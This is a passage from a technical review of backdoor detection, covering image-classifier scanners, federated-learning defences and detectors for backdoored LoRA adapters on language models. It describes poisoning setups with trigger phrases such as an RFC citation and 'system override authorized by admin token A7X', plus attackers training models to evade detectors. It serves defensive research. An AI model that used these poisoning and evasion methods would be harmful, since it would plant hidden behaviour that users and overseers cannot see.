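Mirzaei and colleagues built their benchmark from five image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and PubFig (faces of public figures). For each dataset they trained 160 clean models and 160 backdoored ones, 20 for each of eight attacks. They trained one such set for backdoors with a single target class and another for all-to-all backdoors, where the target depends on the image's true class. They also tested models that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resist small changes to its training images and can hide the signs that other scanners look for.

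The table gives each method's accuracy on ResNet-18 networks, which is the share of models it classified correctly, averaged over the five datasets. MM-BD, UMD and FreeEagle are older scanners.

| Method | Single target | Single target, adversarial training | All-to-all | All-to-all, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
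| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| UMD | 75.4% | 58.0% | 76.1% | 57.7% |
| FreeEagle | 76.3% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 55.4% |

TRODO detects poisoned models almost as well when the attacker uses adversarial training. Mirzaei and colleagues expected this, because such training protects a model around its training images but leaves it easy to manipulate on other inputs.

The comparison with older methods is less reliable. Half the models are clean, so a scanner that never raised an alarm would be 50% accurate, yet some of the older methods did much worse. Neural Cleanse, for example, averaged 23.1% on all-to-all backdoors. Mirzaei and colleagues had set it for an FPR of 5%, but an accuracy that low requires an FPR of at least 54%. The older methods might have scored higher with thresholds that suited these models.

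TRODO's accuracy of 90.7% means that its FPR and the share of backdoored models it misses add up to 18.6%. For TRODO-Zero they add up to 41.2%, so at an FPR of 5% it would miss about 36% of the backdoored models.

Accuracy also varied between attacks, with no obvious trend. On CIFAR-10, TRODO classified every model correctly when the trigger was WaNet's slight warping, but only 78.8% when it was a faint wave pattern. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.0% for the wave pattern and lowest, at 68.1%, for a trigger tailored to each image. The type of network mattered too. For a vision transformer, which differs in design from the ResNets used in most of these experiments, average accuracy on single-target backdoors was 82.8% with clean data and 73.7% without.

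TrojAI, a series of public test collections from the US research agency IARPA, is a harder test because other people trained the models. About half of the models contain backdoors, and some triggers work only in a certain part of the image or together with a certain texture. TRODO's accuracy was 77% to 86% in the first five rounds of the series and 61.3% in round 11, not much better than guessing. An older scanner, K-Arm, was more accurate in three of the first five rounds and reached 91.3% in the easiest round. TrojAI also provides a few clean images with every model, which a federated server would not have.

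TRODO is faster than other scanners, but a server would have to scan far more models than a typical user. In the first five TrojAI rounds, TRODO took two to three minutes per model on one graphics card. At two minutes per model, scanning ten models in each of 1,200 training rounds would take 400 hours. Models for small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, should be faster to scan.

### The choice of probe images

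Mirzaei and colleagues replaced Tiny ImageNet with other public datasets and again measured accuracy on single-target backdoors. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Model's task | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6% | 92.3% | 70.9% | 91.2% |
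| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 82.6% | 96.8% | 91.0% |
| GTSRB | 80.4% | 84.3% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| PubFig | 72.1% | 73.2% | 85.4% | 88.1% |

Probe images that resemble the training data generally work better. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that such images lie closer to the model's decision boundaries, so a small change is more likely to move them across one. BackdoorIndicator's false alarms on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

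Part of the difference may come from the threshold. Each dataset in the table was also used to set the radius and the threshold, so an unsuitable dataset could have produced a bad threshold as well as bad probe images. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

The best result for CIFAR-10 also depends on distorted photographs from STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Before distortion, these photographs are almost a substitute for the training data. A hospital federation, for instance, may not find a public dataset so similar to its scans.

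The number of images matters much less. Using about 100 images, a tenth of the default, lowered TRODO-Zero's average accuracy by only about two percentage points.

TRODO is more sensitive to the confidence level that determines the radius. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.6% with a level of 0.4, 91.0% with the default of 0.5, 81.0% with 0.6 and 87.5% with 0.7. The default was the best of seven levels for four of the five datasets, but accuracy at the levels on either side varies with no clear pattern. A defender without labelled models to test would not know that 0.5 is a good choice, and it may work less well for a different task.

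### Attackers who train against the score

An attacker who knows about TRODO can try to train a backdoored model that evades it. Mirzaei and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first made the model less confident on ordinary images and more confident on OOD ones, which leaves less room for confidence to rise. The second was meant to make the model respond the same way to an OOD image and its altered version. TRODO's accuracy on single-target backdoors fell by about four to five points. The largest loss, about twelve points, came from the second method on all-to-all backdoors.

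Mirzaei and colleagues attribute this resilience to the random distortions, which prevent an attacker from learning exactly what the probe images look like. But the types of distortion are public, and an attacker can generate any number of similar images for training. The printed formula for the second attack also rewards a larger difference between the two responses, the opposite of what the text describes. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the attack was weaker than it should have been.

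### From finished models to single-round updates

Each model in these collections comes from a complete training run by one party. In a federation, the server receives models that differ from G by only a short period of training on one client's data. An attacker can add a little of the backdoor in each round, and it is unclear whether a partly formed backdoor raises the score enough to notice. The flat results for different shares of poisoned data do not settle this, because even a model with 1% poisoned data had a full training run to learn the trigger.

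The clean models are also too uniform. The benchmark varies the dataset, attack and network, but includes no clean models from clients whose training images are mostly trucks or include hardly any birds. Such clients' models differ widely in their OOD prediction bias, and their confidence may also rise by very different amounts. If so, one clean reference model would be a poor guide to what is normal.

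Because half the models are clean and half are backdoored, accuracy overstates how useful the detector would be in practice. Suppose TRODO-Zero's errors are evenly divided, so that it flags 79.4% of poisoned models and 20.6% of clean ones. In a round with one attacker and nine ordinary clients, it would flag an average of 0.8 poisoned updates and 1.9 clean ones, so about 70% of the flagged updates would be clean.

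TRODO needs a new reference model, radius and threshold for each network design, which Mirzaei and colleagues list as a limitation. This is less of a problem for a server, which chooses the design itself and would have to set these up only once.

The problem is worse if an earlier poisoned update has already reached the global model. All ten clients then start from a model with a backdoor, and the clean clients may return models that still contain much of it. TRODO could correctly detect a backdoor in all ten models and still not identify the attacker. The server could compare each model's score with G's, much as DeepSight does with output probabilities, but a benchmark of separately trained models cannot test this.

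## Tests on language-model adapters

The probes described so far send images through image classifiers. People who adapt large language models usually exchange something smaller than a whole model, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. It leaves a pretrained model's weights W₀ frozen and adds a trained correction, so that the model uses

W = W₀ + (a / r) · B · A,

where B and A are thin matrices containing all the trained numbers, r is the dimension they share (the rank) and a is a fixed scale.

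Like a client's update, an adapter is the difference between a known starting point and the result of someone else's private training. The recipient can read all its weights and run the combined model, but cannot see the training data. On public hubs such as Hugging Face, people download finished adapters from strangers. In decentralised fine-tuning, which has no central server, participants send adapters to their neighbours in every round and average the ones they receive.

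### What counts as unfamiliar text

Few prompts are as clearly out of distribution for a language model as a handwritten letter is for a model that sorts photographs, because the language model's original training covers so much text. The term makes more sense relative to the adapter's task. A prompt can fall outside the task altogether, like a request for a recipe sent to an adapter that sorts complaints. It can also be an ordinary prompt for the task with added words that should not change the answer.

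None of the three adapter studies below uses prompts from outside the task as probes, though these are the closest match to the letters and noise in the image methods. One difficulty may be that a language model can reply to an irrelevant prompt in countless ways. An image classifier has to choose one of its classes even for noise, so a server can count its answers.

### How far a backdoor spreads from its trigger

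Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to label prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a language model's instructions. To plant a backdoor, Lelle put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document, in front of some injections and labelled them benign. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, adding 25 such examples to 546 clean ones gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as for a clean adapter.

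Lelle then put other phrases in front of the test injections. The table shows the share of these injections that each adapter classified as benign, for Qwen adapters trained with 15 and 25 poisoned examples and for one adapter on Llama 3.2, a one-billion-parameter model from a different family.

| Phrase in front of the prompt | Qwen, 15 examples | Qwen, 25 examples | Llama, 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
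| The trained trigger | 25% | 100% | 97% |
| Other RFC citations with a section | 16% | 92% | 26% |
| RFC citations without a section | 11% | 81% | 27% |
| Other standards with a section | 8% | 20% | 48% |
| Rare phrases | 3% | 3% | 22% |
| Claims of authority | 2% | 1% | 8% |

The Qwen adapter reacted mainly to "RFC", and rare phrases had almost no effect. Lelle had expected it to learn a general pattern, such as any technical citation with a section number. The result suggests that a defender can't rely on just any strange text as a probe. In the image experiments, by contrast, a backdoor seemed to affect unfamiliar inputs that had little in common with its trigger.

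Llama, trained on the same data, instead learned to react to the opening word "per". Phrases that began with those letters activated the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time on the two adapters with strong backdoors. One such phrase was "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a nonsense control. Llama splits "perfunctory" into pieces, the first of which is the same "per" that opens the trigger. This phrase accounts for most of the 22% in the table.

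The spread also depends on the trigger. Lelle trained three more Qwen adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which is longer and contains mostly common words. Close variants of the phrase activated the backdoor 58% to 70% of the time, but no other category exceeded 3%. Lelle suggests that a backdoor learns to respond to a single rare word if the trigger contains one, and otherwise to a combination of several words.

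### Probing with guessed phrases

Lelle's detector uses this spread. It puts each phrase p from a list in front of the test injections and records r_p, the share that the adapter calls benign. It then computes two scores:

gap = max r_p − mean r_p,

mean attack rate = mean r_p.

The gap is large when one phrase works much better than the rest, as with a weak backdoor that has barely spread to other phrases. The mean attack rate rises when many phrases work. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among four clean adapters, then tested 30 adapters, each trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples.

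| Phrases in the list | Caught by the gap | Caught by the mean attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The defender doesn't need the exact trigger, but a phrase that shares the right word with it helps a great deal. Every adapter the detector missed was trained on at most 19 poisoned examples, so its backdoor was still unreliable.

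The result for 15 phrases may be too optimistic for other triggers, because the RFC backdoor had spread slightly to other technical standards on the list. The "system override" backdoor had not spread to them, and the list contained no phrase related to it. Its three adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for a clean adapter. The mean attack rate detected two of the three, and the other was at the threshold.

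Lelle applied the same thresholds to Qwen 7B adapters and to the Llama adapters, and all nine poisoned adapters exceeded them. Lelle concludes that the detector transfers between models without adjustment. But the test included only one clean adapter for each model, so it provides very little evidence about false alarms. In the "system override" experiment, a clean Qwen adapter had a gap of 3.1 points with the full list, which would have been a false alarm at the threshold of 2.5. That list had 45 phrases instead of about 20, and a longer list gives a clean adapter more chances to produce one high value. The test set has only 60 injections, so one extra mistake on a phrase raises the gap by about 1.6 points.

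These phrases are out of distribution for the adapter's task in that their words are unfamiliar, but the prompts that follow them are in distribution because they come from the task's own labelled test set. The server in the image simulations did not have such a set. The detector also counts only injections that pass as benign, which is the obvious error for someone attacking a security filter to aim for. A defender could easily check for the opposite error too, but an adapter that writes free text has far too many possible targets to check them all.

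### A refusal probe and a vote

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, designed CHORUS, a defence for adapters on models that generate free text. They simulated 16 participants, each connected to three neighbours, over 24 rounds. The participants fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B on two public collections of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly-15k, which were divided very unevenly among them (alpha 0.1). One attacker inserted the word "BadMagic" into 15% or 30% of its instructions and replaced their answers with a fixed refusal, aiming to make other participants' models refuse any request that contained the word.

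Each receiver picks a probe word at random from a list of 10,000 dictionary words and keeps it throughout. Suppose that it picks "Placid". It then builds 30 prompts from private data that it has set aside. Each prompt contains two ordinary questions with their answers, a third question that includes "Placid" and has a refusal as its answer, and a new question that also includes "Placid". The receiver runs the incoming adapter on all 30 and computes

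s = the share of the 30 prompts that the adapter refuses.

A clean adapter usually follows the two ordinary examples and answers the question. A poisoned adapter copies the refusal much more often. The receiver flags the adapter if s exceeds 25%, then compares scores with the sender's other neighbours. The receiver and these neighbours reject the adapter if more than half of their scores exceed 25%. The vote protects a receiver whose own probe misses the backdoor, but it requires most of the sender's neighbours to be honest.

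CHORUS adds another check, the movability test, which looks for a refusal that the sender's adapter has memorised. The receiver replaces the refusal in the example with a helpful answer and searches the adapter's most likely outputs for phrases that keep recurring. It then shows each recovered phrase y as an example answer and measures the increase Δ(y) in its average log-probability per token. A clean adapter finds the phrase much more likely after seeing it, whereas an adapter that has memorised it hardly changes. The receiver compares the sender's adapter with its own:

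ratio = Δ_sender(y) / Δ_receiver(y),

and rejects the sender if the ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase. It skips generic phrases such as "Here is the", which barely move its own adapter either.

The table compares CHORUS with AlignIns, a detector that rejects adapters whose weights point in a different direction from those of the other adapters or have unusual signs. The ASR figures are averages over the attacker's neighbours.

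| Model and data | ASR, no defence | ASR, CHORUS | CHORUS TPR | CHORUS FPR | AlignIns TPR | AlignIns FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% | 92.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 100% | 2.8% | 96.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 4.7% | 96.3% | 35.7% |

AlignIns has the same weakness as FLAME. It looks for an outlier among three incoming adapters and nearly always finds one, so it discards about a third of the clean adapters whatever the attacker does. CHORUS avoids this by evaluating each adapter's behaviour, but it makes training take three to four times as long.

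On Llama-2 with Alpaca, the refusal probe with voting caught 90.3% of the poisoned adapters by itself, and the movability test caught 91.8%. The probe works from the first round, after 25 training steps. This is encouraging because TRODO was tested on finished models, which left open whether a partly formed backdoor could be detected. The attacker's average score fell from 93.3% in round 3 to 46.7% in round 24. Biswas and colleagues think that examples in the prompt have less influence once the adapter has memorised its own trigger. The movability test misses poisoned adapters in the early rounds, when it has collected few phrases, but works in the later ones.

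Another experiment tested an attacker who knew the probe words and trained the adapter to answer normally when they appeared. The probe still detected this attacker early on, but by round 15 its three scores were 16.7% or lower, and only the movability test rejected the adapter. This was a single run, and the attacker did not try to evade the movability test.

### How CHORUS set its thresholds

The 25% threshold comes from *ICLScan*, a 2025 method for testing a single language model. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), *ICLScan* sets the threshold just below the share of backdoor examples in the prompt. In CHORUS, one in three examples is a backdoor example (33%), so 25% fits the rule. The rule is attractive because it depends on the prompt, which the defender controls, rather than on the attacker's ASR.

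Biswas and colleagues found the same detections with any threshold from 15% to 25%. But clean adapters sometimes came close to the threshold. In one test with uneven data, clean adapters refused 20% of the prompts for one probe word, and two more refusals out of 30 would have put them over the threshold.

The movability threshold of 0.1 was chosen after seeing results from labelled adapters. The attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024 and the honest ones never fell below 0.110, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups without error. But 0.1 is close to the lowest honest ratio, and honest adapters in another dataset could easily fall below it.

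### Whether the refusal probe relies on coexistence

*ICLScan* relies on a finding that resembles the coexistence effect. A language model with a backdoor readily learns a second trigger with the same target from a few examples in its prompt. In both cases, one backdoor helps another with the same target. BackdoorIndicator plants its association before the attacker trains, whereas in CHORUS the attacker's backdoor comes first. The receiver's association in CHORUS exists only in the prompt, so it doesn't have to survive any training.

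The explanation probably also differs from Li and Dai's, which depends on triggered images being out of distribution. Biswas and colleagues tried an ordinary probe word, "the". With evenly divided data, the poisoned adapter refused 60.0% of the prompts and a clean one refused 6.7%. With uneven data, the figures were 30.0% and 0.0%. The poisoned adapter refused more often when the probe word was "placid" (86.7% with even data and 53.3% with uneven data), so an unusual word helps but isn't necessary. Biswas and colleagues conclude that a backdoored adapter copies refusals more readily whatever the probe word is.

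CHORUS's probe prompts come from the same collections as the training data, and a common word is enough for the trigger, so the probes are not strictly OOD. Like the image methods, they use an invented trigger to test for an unknown one.

The probe might wrongly flag an honest participant whose data teach the model to decline certain questions, such as requests for a diagnosis, because that participant's model could also copy refusals readily. The experiments include no such participant. The probe also tests only for backdoors that produce refusals, not for those that insert advertisements or false answers. The movability test might recover other fixed phrases, but Biswas and colleagues tested it only on refusals.

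### Reading the weights alone

Defenders can also examine an adapter without running it, so they don't have to choose probes. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, including the size of the update and how far a single direction dominates it. They trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers, and it correctly labelled all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three model families.

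The classifier reached 100% accuracy after training on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each family. The poisoned training adapters used two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", at poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. The test adapters used the same triggers and rates, so the result shows only that the classifier can recognise new examples of a known attack. Lelle's detector and CHORUS's refusal probe face a harder problem because they need no poisoned examples for training. The test adapters also changed only the layer that the classifier examines. Lelle traced a backdoor in Qwen mainly to the feed-forward blocks, which the classifier does not examine.

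Biswas and colleagues fitted the classifier to correctly labelled adapters and tested it in their own simulation. It caught the usual attacker, who ignores the neighbours' adapters, without any false alarms. But it missed all 22 adapters from an attacker who averaged in the neighbours' adapters like everyone else, although that attacker's ASR was 100%. The classifier had learned to detect skipped averaging rather than backdoors. CHORUS caught both attackers every time.

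Lelle's own weight statistic had a similar problem. It measures how much the size of the update varies across the parts of the network, and on the smaller Qwen model it separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. On the larger Qwen model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poison did. The best of 19 such statistics caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters on that model without a false alarm. Khilar (2026) found in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that clean models can also look suspicious when they are trained with a different recipe.

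*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that ordinary comparisons between clean and poisoned models do not show whether a detector has found the backdoor or only other effects of the training that introduced it. A model that repeatedly sees a phrase in training may learn to recognise it even if the phrase never changes the answer. The TrojAI collections therefore include clean models trained on data that contain the trigger with correct labels. The same control would help with adapters. If Lelle trained an adapter on injections that cite RFC 8472 and are correctly labelled as injections, a good detector should accept it.

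## Calibrating a detection score against clean references

A defender can learn little from a detection score without knowing what scores clean models get. BackdoorIndicator and Coward use fixed thresholds that worked in their designers' simulations, but BackdoorIndicator rejected nearly every clean update in Dao and colleagues' benchmark.

A defender can instead score a reference set of models believed to be clean and derive the threshold from the results. If the defender knew the exact distribution of clean models' scores (the null distribution), they could set the threshold for any false positive rate (FPR). For an FPR of 5%, the threshold would be the score that only 5% of clean models exceed. For Coward, where low scores are suspicious, it would be the score that only 5% of clean models fall below. In practice, the defender has at most a few references and has to make an assumption about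 the rest of the distribution.

### A normal curve fitted to one model

TRODO, the scanner that measures how far small changes to OOD images raise a model's confidence, uses a single clean reference model. Mirzaei and colleagues fit a normal curve to that model's scores on individual images. They truncate the curve because the rise in confidence has limits. The threshold is

τ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N)), with N = 50,

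where Φ gives the share of the fitted curve below a value. The root appears because they want the largest of 50 independent scores to stay below τ with probability 95%. Each score must then stay below it with probability 0.95^(1/50), or about 99.9%. On a normal curve, before truncation, this point lies 3.08 standard deviations above the mean.

However, the algorithm compares a different quantity with τ. The printed condition concerns the largest of 50 values of −log(1 − S_i), where S_i is the rise in confidence on one image, but the algorithm uses the average rise over all the probe images. If the 1,000 images are independent, the standard error of this average is about a thirtieth of the standard deviation between images, which puts τ about 97 standard errors above the mean. The test would almost never flag the reference model, so the 5% in the formula is not the FPR.

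The FPR depends on how much the average score varies between clean models, and a single reference model provides no information about that. Another clean model might respond slightly more strongly to every image, which would raise its average score even if its scores varied no more between images.

The cut-off could also be too high for any model to exceed. On a ten-class task, the reference model's average score is about 0.4 by design, and no model can average much more than 0.9. Without truncation, a model could exceed the cut-off only if the standard deviation between images were below about 0.16, since (0.9 − 0.4) / 3.08 ≈ 0.16.

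The normal curve is a strong assumption, because 50 values are too few to check what happens once in a thousand. For a distribution of any shape, Cantelli's inequality allows up to 1 / (1 + 3.08²), or 9.5%, of values to lie more than 3.08 standard deviations above the mean, compared with only 0.1% under a normal curve. TRODO's threshold worked fairly well on Mirzaei and colleagues' own benchmark, but that doesn't guarantee it will work on other models.

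### Ranking a model among clean ones

Defenders can avoid assuming a shape by using ranks. Suppose that a defender has N clean reference models and receives a new clean model that someone produced in the same way. If every ordering of the N + 1 scores is equally likely, the scores are exchangeable, and the new model has the highest one with probability 1 / (N + 1). Conformal prediction builds on this fact. For a new model with score s, it computes

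p = (1 + number of references that score at least s) / (N + 1),

and the defender flags the model if p is no greater than a chosen level α. A clean model then has at most a 5% chance of being flagged at α = 5%, whatever the shape of the null distribution.

With N clean references, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (N + 1), so flagging a model at the 5% level requires at least 19 references. With ten references, even a model that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 9.1%.

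The 5% is an average over all the reference sets that the defender might have drawn. A server that draws one set and keeps it could be unlucky. If its threshold is the largest of N reference scores, its actual FPR exceeds x with probability (1 − x)^N:

| References | Expected FPR | Chance that FPR exceeds 5% | Chance that FPR exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 81% | 66% |
| 9 | 10% | 63% | 39% |
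| 19 | 5% | 38% | 14% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

A server therefore needs 59 references to be 95% sure that its FPR is 5% or less. Lelle's thresholds for the adapter probes came from four clean adapters, which corresponds to the first row of the table, so false alarms on a fifth of clean adapters would be unsurprising.

### CBD and its shadow models

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) applies this ranking to backdoor detection. The defender trains clean "shadow models" on a small set of clean images from the task, using the same architecture as the model under inspection. The experiments used 100 shadow models for most datasets.

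Their detection score is called the local dominant probability. The defender takes one image from each of the K classes, makes 1,024 copies of it with different random noise, and records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. Averaging over the K images gives one share per class, and the score is the largest:

s(w) = max over c of (1/K) · Σ p_c(x_k),

where p_c(x_k) is the share of noisy copies of image x_k that the model assigns to class c. If a backdoor has a small trigger that still works under noise, many noisy copies should fall into the target class even though nobody added the trigger.

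CBD's probe images start as ordinary task images, but added noise makes them close to OOD inputs. In their comparison with other detectors, Xiang and colleagues increased the noise until the shadow models gave the noisy copies their original class less than 10% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Clean models' predictions were also heavily skewed towards one class under such noise. In one test on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, clean models had an average score of about 0.44, whereas an even spread over ten classes would give 0.1. This looks like the same OOD prediction bias that caused false alarms in BackdoorIndicator. CBD measures the bias in clean models before setting a threshold, but does not remove it.

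### What trimming costs

Shadow models learn from less data than the models they stand in for. Xiang and colleagues found that their scores are more variable and include some very high values, which push the threshold up and let poisoned models pass. They therefore treat the m highest reference scores as outliers. Their p-value is

q = 1 − (1 + min(b, N − m)) / (N − m + 1),

where b is the number of references that score below the new model. As printed, this formula lacks the extra 1 that keeps the standard p-value above zero. A model that outscores every reference gets q = 0 however few references there are, so the minimum of 19 does not apply to CBD. With ten references and no trimming, CBD would flag such a model at a nominal 5%, but the expected FPR would be 9.1%.

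Xiang and colleagues' theorem on false positives accounts for this. It bounds the FPR, which varies with the references drawn, by a random variable with a Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l) distribution, where l is α(N − m + 1) rounded down. The bound's mean is (m + l + 1) / (N + 1), which approaches α + (1 − α)β as the number of references grows, where β is the trimmed share m/N. At α = 5% with a fifth of the references trimmed, the limit is 24%.

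The table shows the effect of trimming on CIFAR-10 with 100 shadow models. The triggers are a small square, a faint chessboard pattern and a pattern blended into the image. The TPR columns show the share of attacks that CBD detected.

| References trimmed | Average FPR bound | Measured FPR | TPR, square | TPR, chessboard | TPR, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 45% |
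| 10% | 14.9% | 20% | 75% | 100% | 55% |
| 20% | 24.8% | 25% | 75% | 100% | 60% |

The measured FPR of 20% is above the average bound in the second row, but it probably comes from only about 20 clean models, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The FPR was zero at all three settings on traffic signs and house numbers, so a defender who saw only those two datasets might think that trimming doesn't raise the FPR.

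The theorem also requires that, for every threshold, the share of shadow models scoring above it is at least as large as the share of real clean models. Xiang and colleagues confirmed this on their four datasets. Higher shadow-model scores keep the FPR below the bound but reduce detections. When they trained the CIFAR-10 shadow models on only 100 images per class, the TPR for the square trigger fell from 75% to 35% with a fifth of the references trimmed. Trimming two fifths brought it back to 60%.

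### A detection guarantee for some attacks

CBD also provides a condition under which it is certain to detect a backdoor. Let Δ be the largest distance, in pixel values, by which the trigger changes any of the K images. Let π be the smallest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still receive the target class, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and s* the reference score that the model must exceed. CBD detects the backdoor if

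Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s*)),

where Φ is now the standard normal distribution.

The model assigns at least a share π of the noisy copies of the triggered images to the target class. Removing the trigger moves the centre of the noise by at most Δ. Because the noise is normally distributed, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the model must still assign at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of the copies to the target class. The detection score is at least as large as this lower bound, so it exceeds the threshold s* whenever the bound does.

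For example, with the σ of 1.14 that Xiang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a trigger with Δ = 0.75, and π = 95%, the model must assign at least 84% of the noisy copies without the trigger to the target class. If s* is 0.6, detection is certain, and would remain so for any Δ below about 1.59.

Detection is therefore easiest to guarantee for small, reliable triggers. At their best settings, Xiang and colleagues detected 98% of 50 random-pattern attacks on CIFAR-10 with Δ up to 0.75, and the guarantee also covered 98%. The false positive rate was 6%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, they detected 72% and the guarantee covered 40%. The guarantee covered at most 25% of the square-trigger attacks on CIFAR-10, because the square changes the image much more.

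The condition describes a set of attacks that would fail, but it depends on Δ and π, which the attacker chooses and the defender never sees. The defender therefore can't tell whether the current attack belongs to that set. WaNet's trigger, a slight warping, escapes CBD because noise disrupts it. Xiang and colleagues reply that such a trigger also stops working if the user adds noise to every input and takes a majority vote, but someone would have to deploy that as a separate defence.

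### Random labels instead of reference models

A defender can also calculate the null distribution exactly, without any clean models, if the randomness comes from the defender's own choices. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this in *DyePack* to detect language models that had trained on a public benchmark's test questions. They add questions containing B different trigger phrases to the benchmark. For each phrase, they secretly draw one of K answer options at random and mark it as correct on every question with that phrase. They later ask a model these questions, find its most common answer for each phrase, and count how many of the B answers match the secret draws.

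A model that never saw the labels matches each one with probability 1/K. The number of matches M therefore follows a binomial distribution:

P(M ≥ t) = Σ C(B, i) · (1/K)^i · (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = t to B.

With eight phrases and ten options, a clean model matches at least two labels 18.7% of the time, at least three 3.8% of the time and at least four 0.5% of the time. A threshold of four matches therefore has a false positive rate of 0.5%, and establishing this requires no reference model.

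This holds however biased the model is. If a clean model always answers "A", each secret label still has a one in ten chance of being "A". Cheng and colleagues point out that such a model would raise a false alarm 10% of the time with a single phrase, which is why they use several. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, five models matched seven or eight of the eight labels after training on the test set, compared with none or one before.

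The false positive rate (FPR) is an average over the random labels. Once the defender has fixed the labels, a clean model whose outputs on the probes never change either always passes or always fails. Clean models with similar outputs would also tend to fail together.

BackdoorIndicator also uses random labels, but this calculation does not apply to it. The binomial formula assumes that a clean model's predictions are independent of the labels, but every client starts from a model that the server has already trained on them. If the server left the labels out of training, the predictions of clean and poisoned models would both be independent of them, so the test could not tell the two apart. DyePack detects training on the defender's data, whereas a server needs to detect training on the attacker's data, for which it has no labels.

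### Percentiles and the largest clean score

The simplest rule is to set the threshold at a high percentile of the reference scores. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the 95th percentile in BEAT, which decides whether a single prompt to a language model contains a trigger, so its references are prompts instead of models. BEAT combines the user's prompt with a harmful request that the model normally refuses, samples ten short replies, and measures how much they differ from the replies to the harmful request alone. If the prompt contains a trigger that switches off the model's refusals, the replies change a lot.

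Yi and colleagues computed the percentile from 100 trigger-free prompts and tested it on the other half of the same collection. The FPR was 5% for a Llama model and 7% to 8% for a Mistral model, and the TPR was 99% to 100%. With so few prompts, chance would typically move the measured FPR by about three percentage points, so the results are consistent with the intended 5%. The ranking argument predicts this when the references and test cases come from the same source, but the rule does not control the FPR when the sources differ.

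Khilar tested a case in which they did differ. The detector reads the weights of fine-tuned language models without running them and measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the network's response to each word. The threshold was the largest score among clean models not used to build the detector. Two more clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. The detector therefore flagged these two of the six clean models in the test, although its false positive rate had been zero when all the models used the same training recipe.

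Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the median size among clean models before computing the score. The detector then flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the run. The score of one backdoored model, trained at twice the usual learning rate, fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. The correction works because a different learning rate mostly affects the size of the weight changes, which the defender can measure. Differences in the clients' data may not have such a simple effect.

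The highest score from a clean model is also unstable. Khilar measured it at particular places in the network and found that, at the same place, it differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0 between two clean models. When Khilar divided the scores by these values to try to make different parts of the network comparable, the method named the trigger in only three of eight ordinary backdoored models, instead of all eight.

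With the maximum reference score as the threshold, each new reference can raise the threshold but never lower it, so collecting more references reduces the TPR as well as the FPR. A percentile threshold instead settles at a fixed value as references accumulate.

### Reference clients in a federation

A federated server could create references by imitating clean clients. It would copy the global model that it sends out, train each copy for as long as a client trains, and score the results. This takes less compute than training complete shadow models, since 59 imitation clients need about as much as six rounds with ten real ones. But the server has no photographs from the task, so it would have to train the copies on public substitutes, and it does not know how the real clients train.

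CBD's references differ from real models in a safe direction, because training on less data raises their scores. A server's references could easily score lower than real clients' models instead. If the server trains its copies on balanced public data, they may favour any class only slightly, while a client with skewed data may return a model that heavily favours one. Under a score like BackdoorIndicator's, that model would rank above nearly all the references, and the FPR could be far higher than intended.

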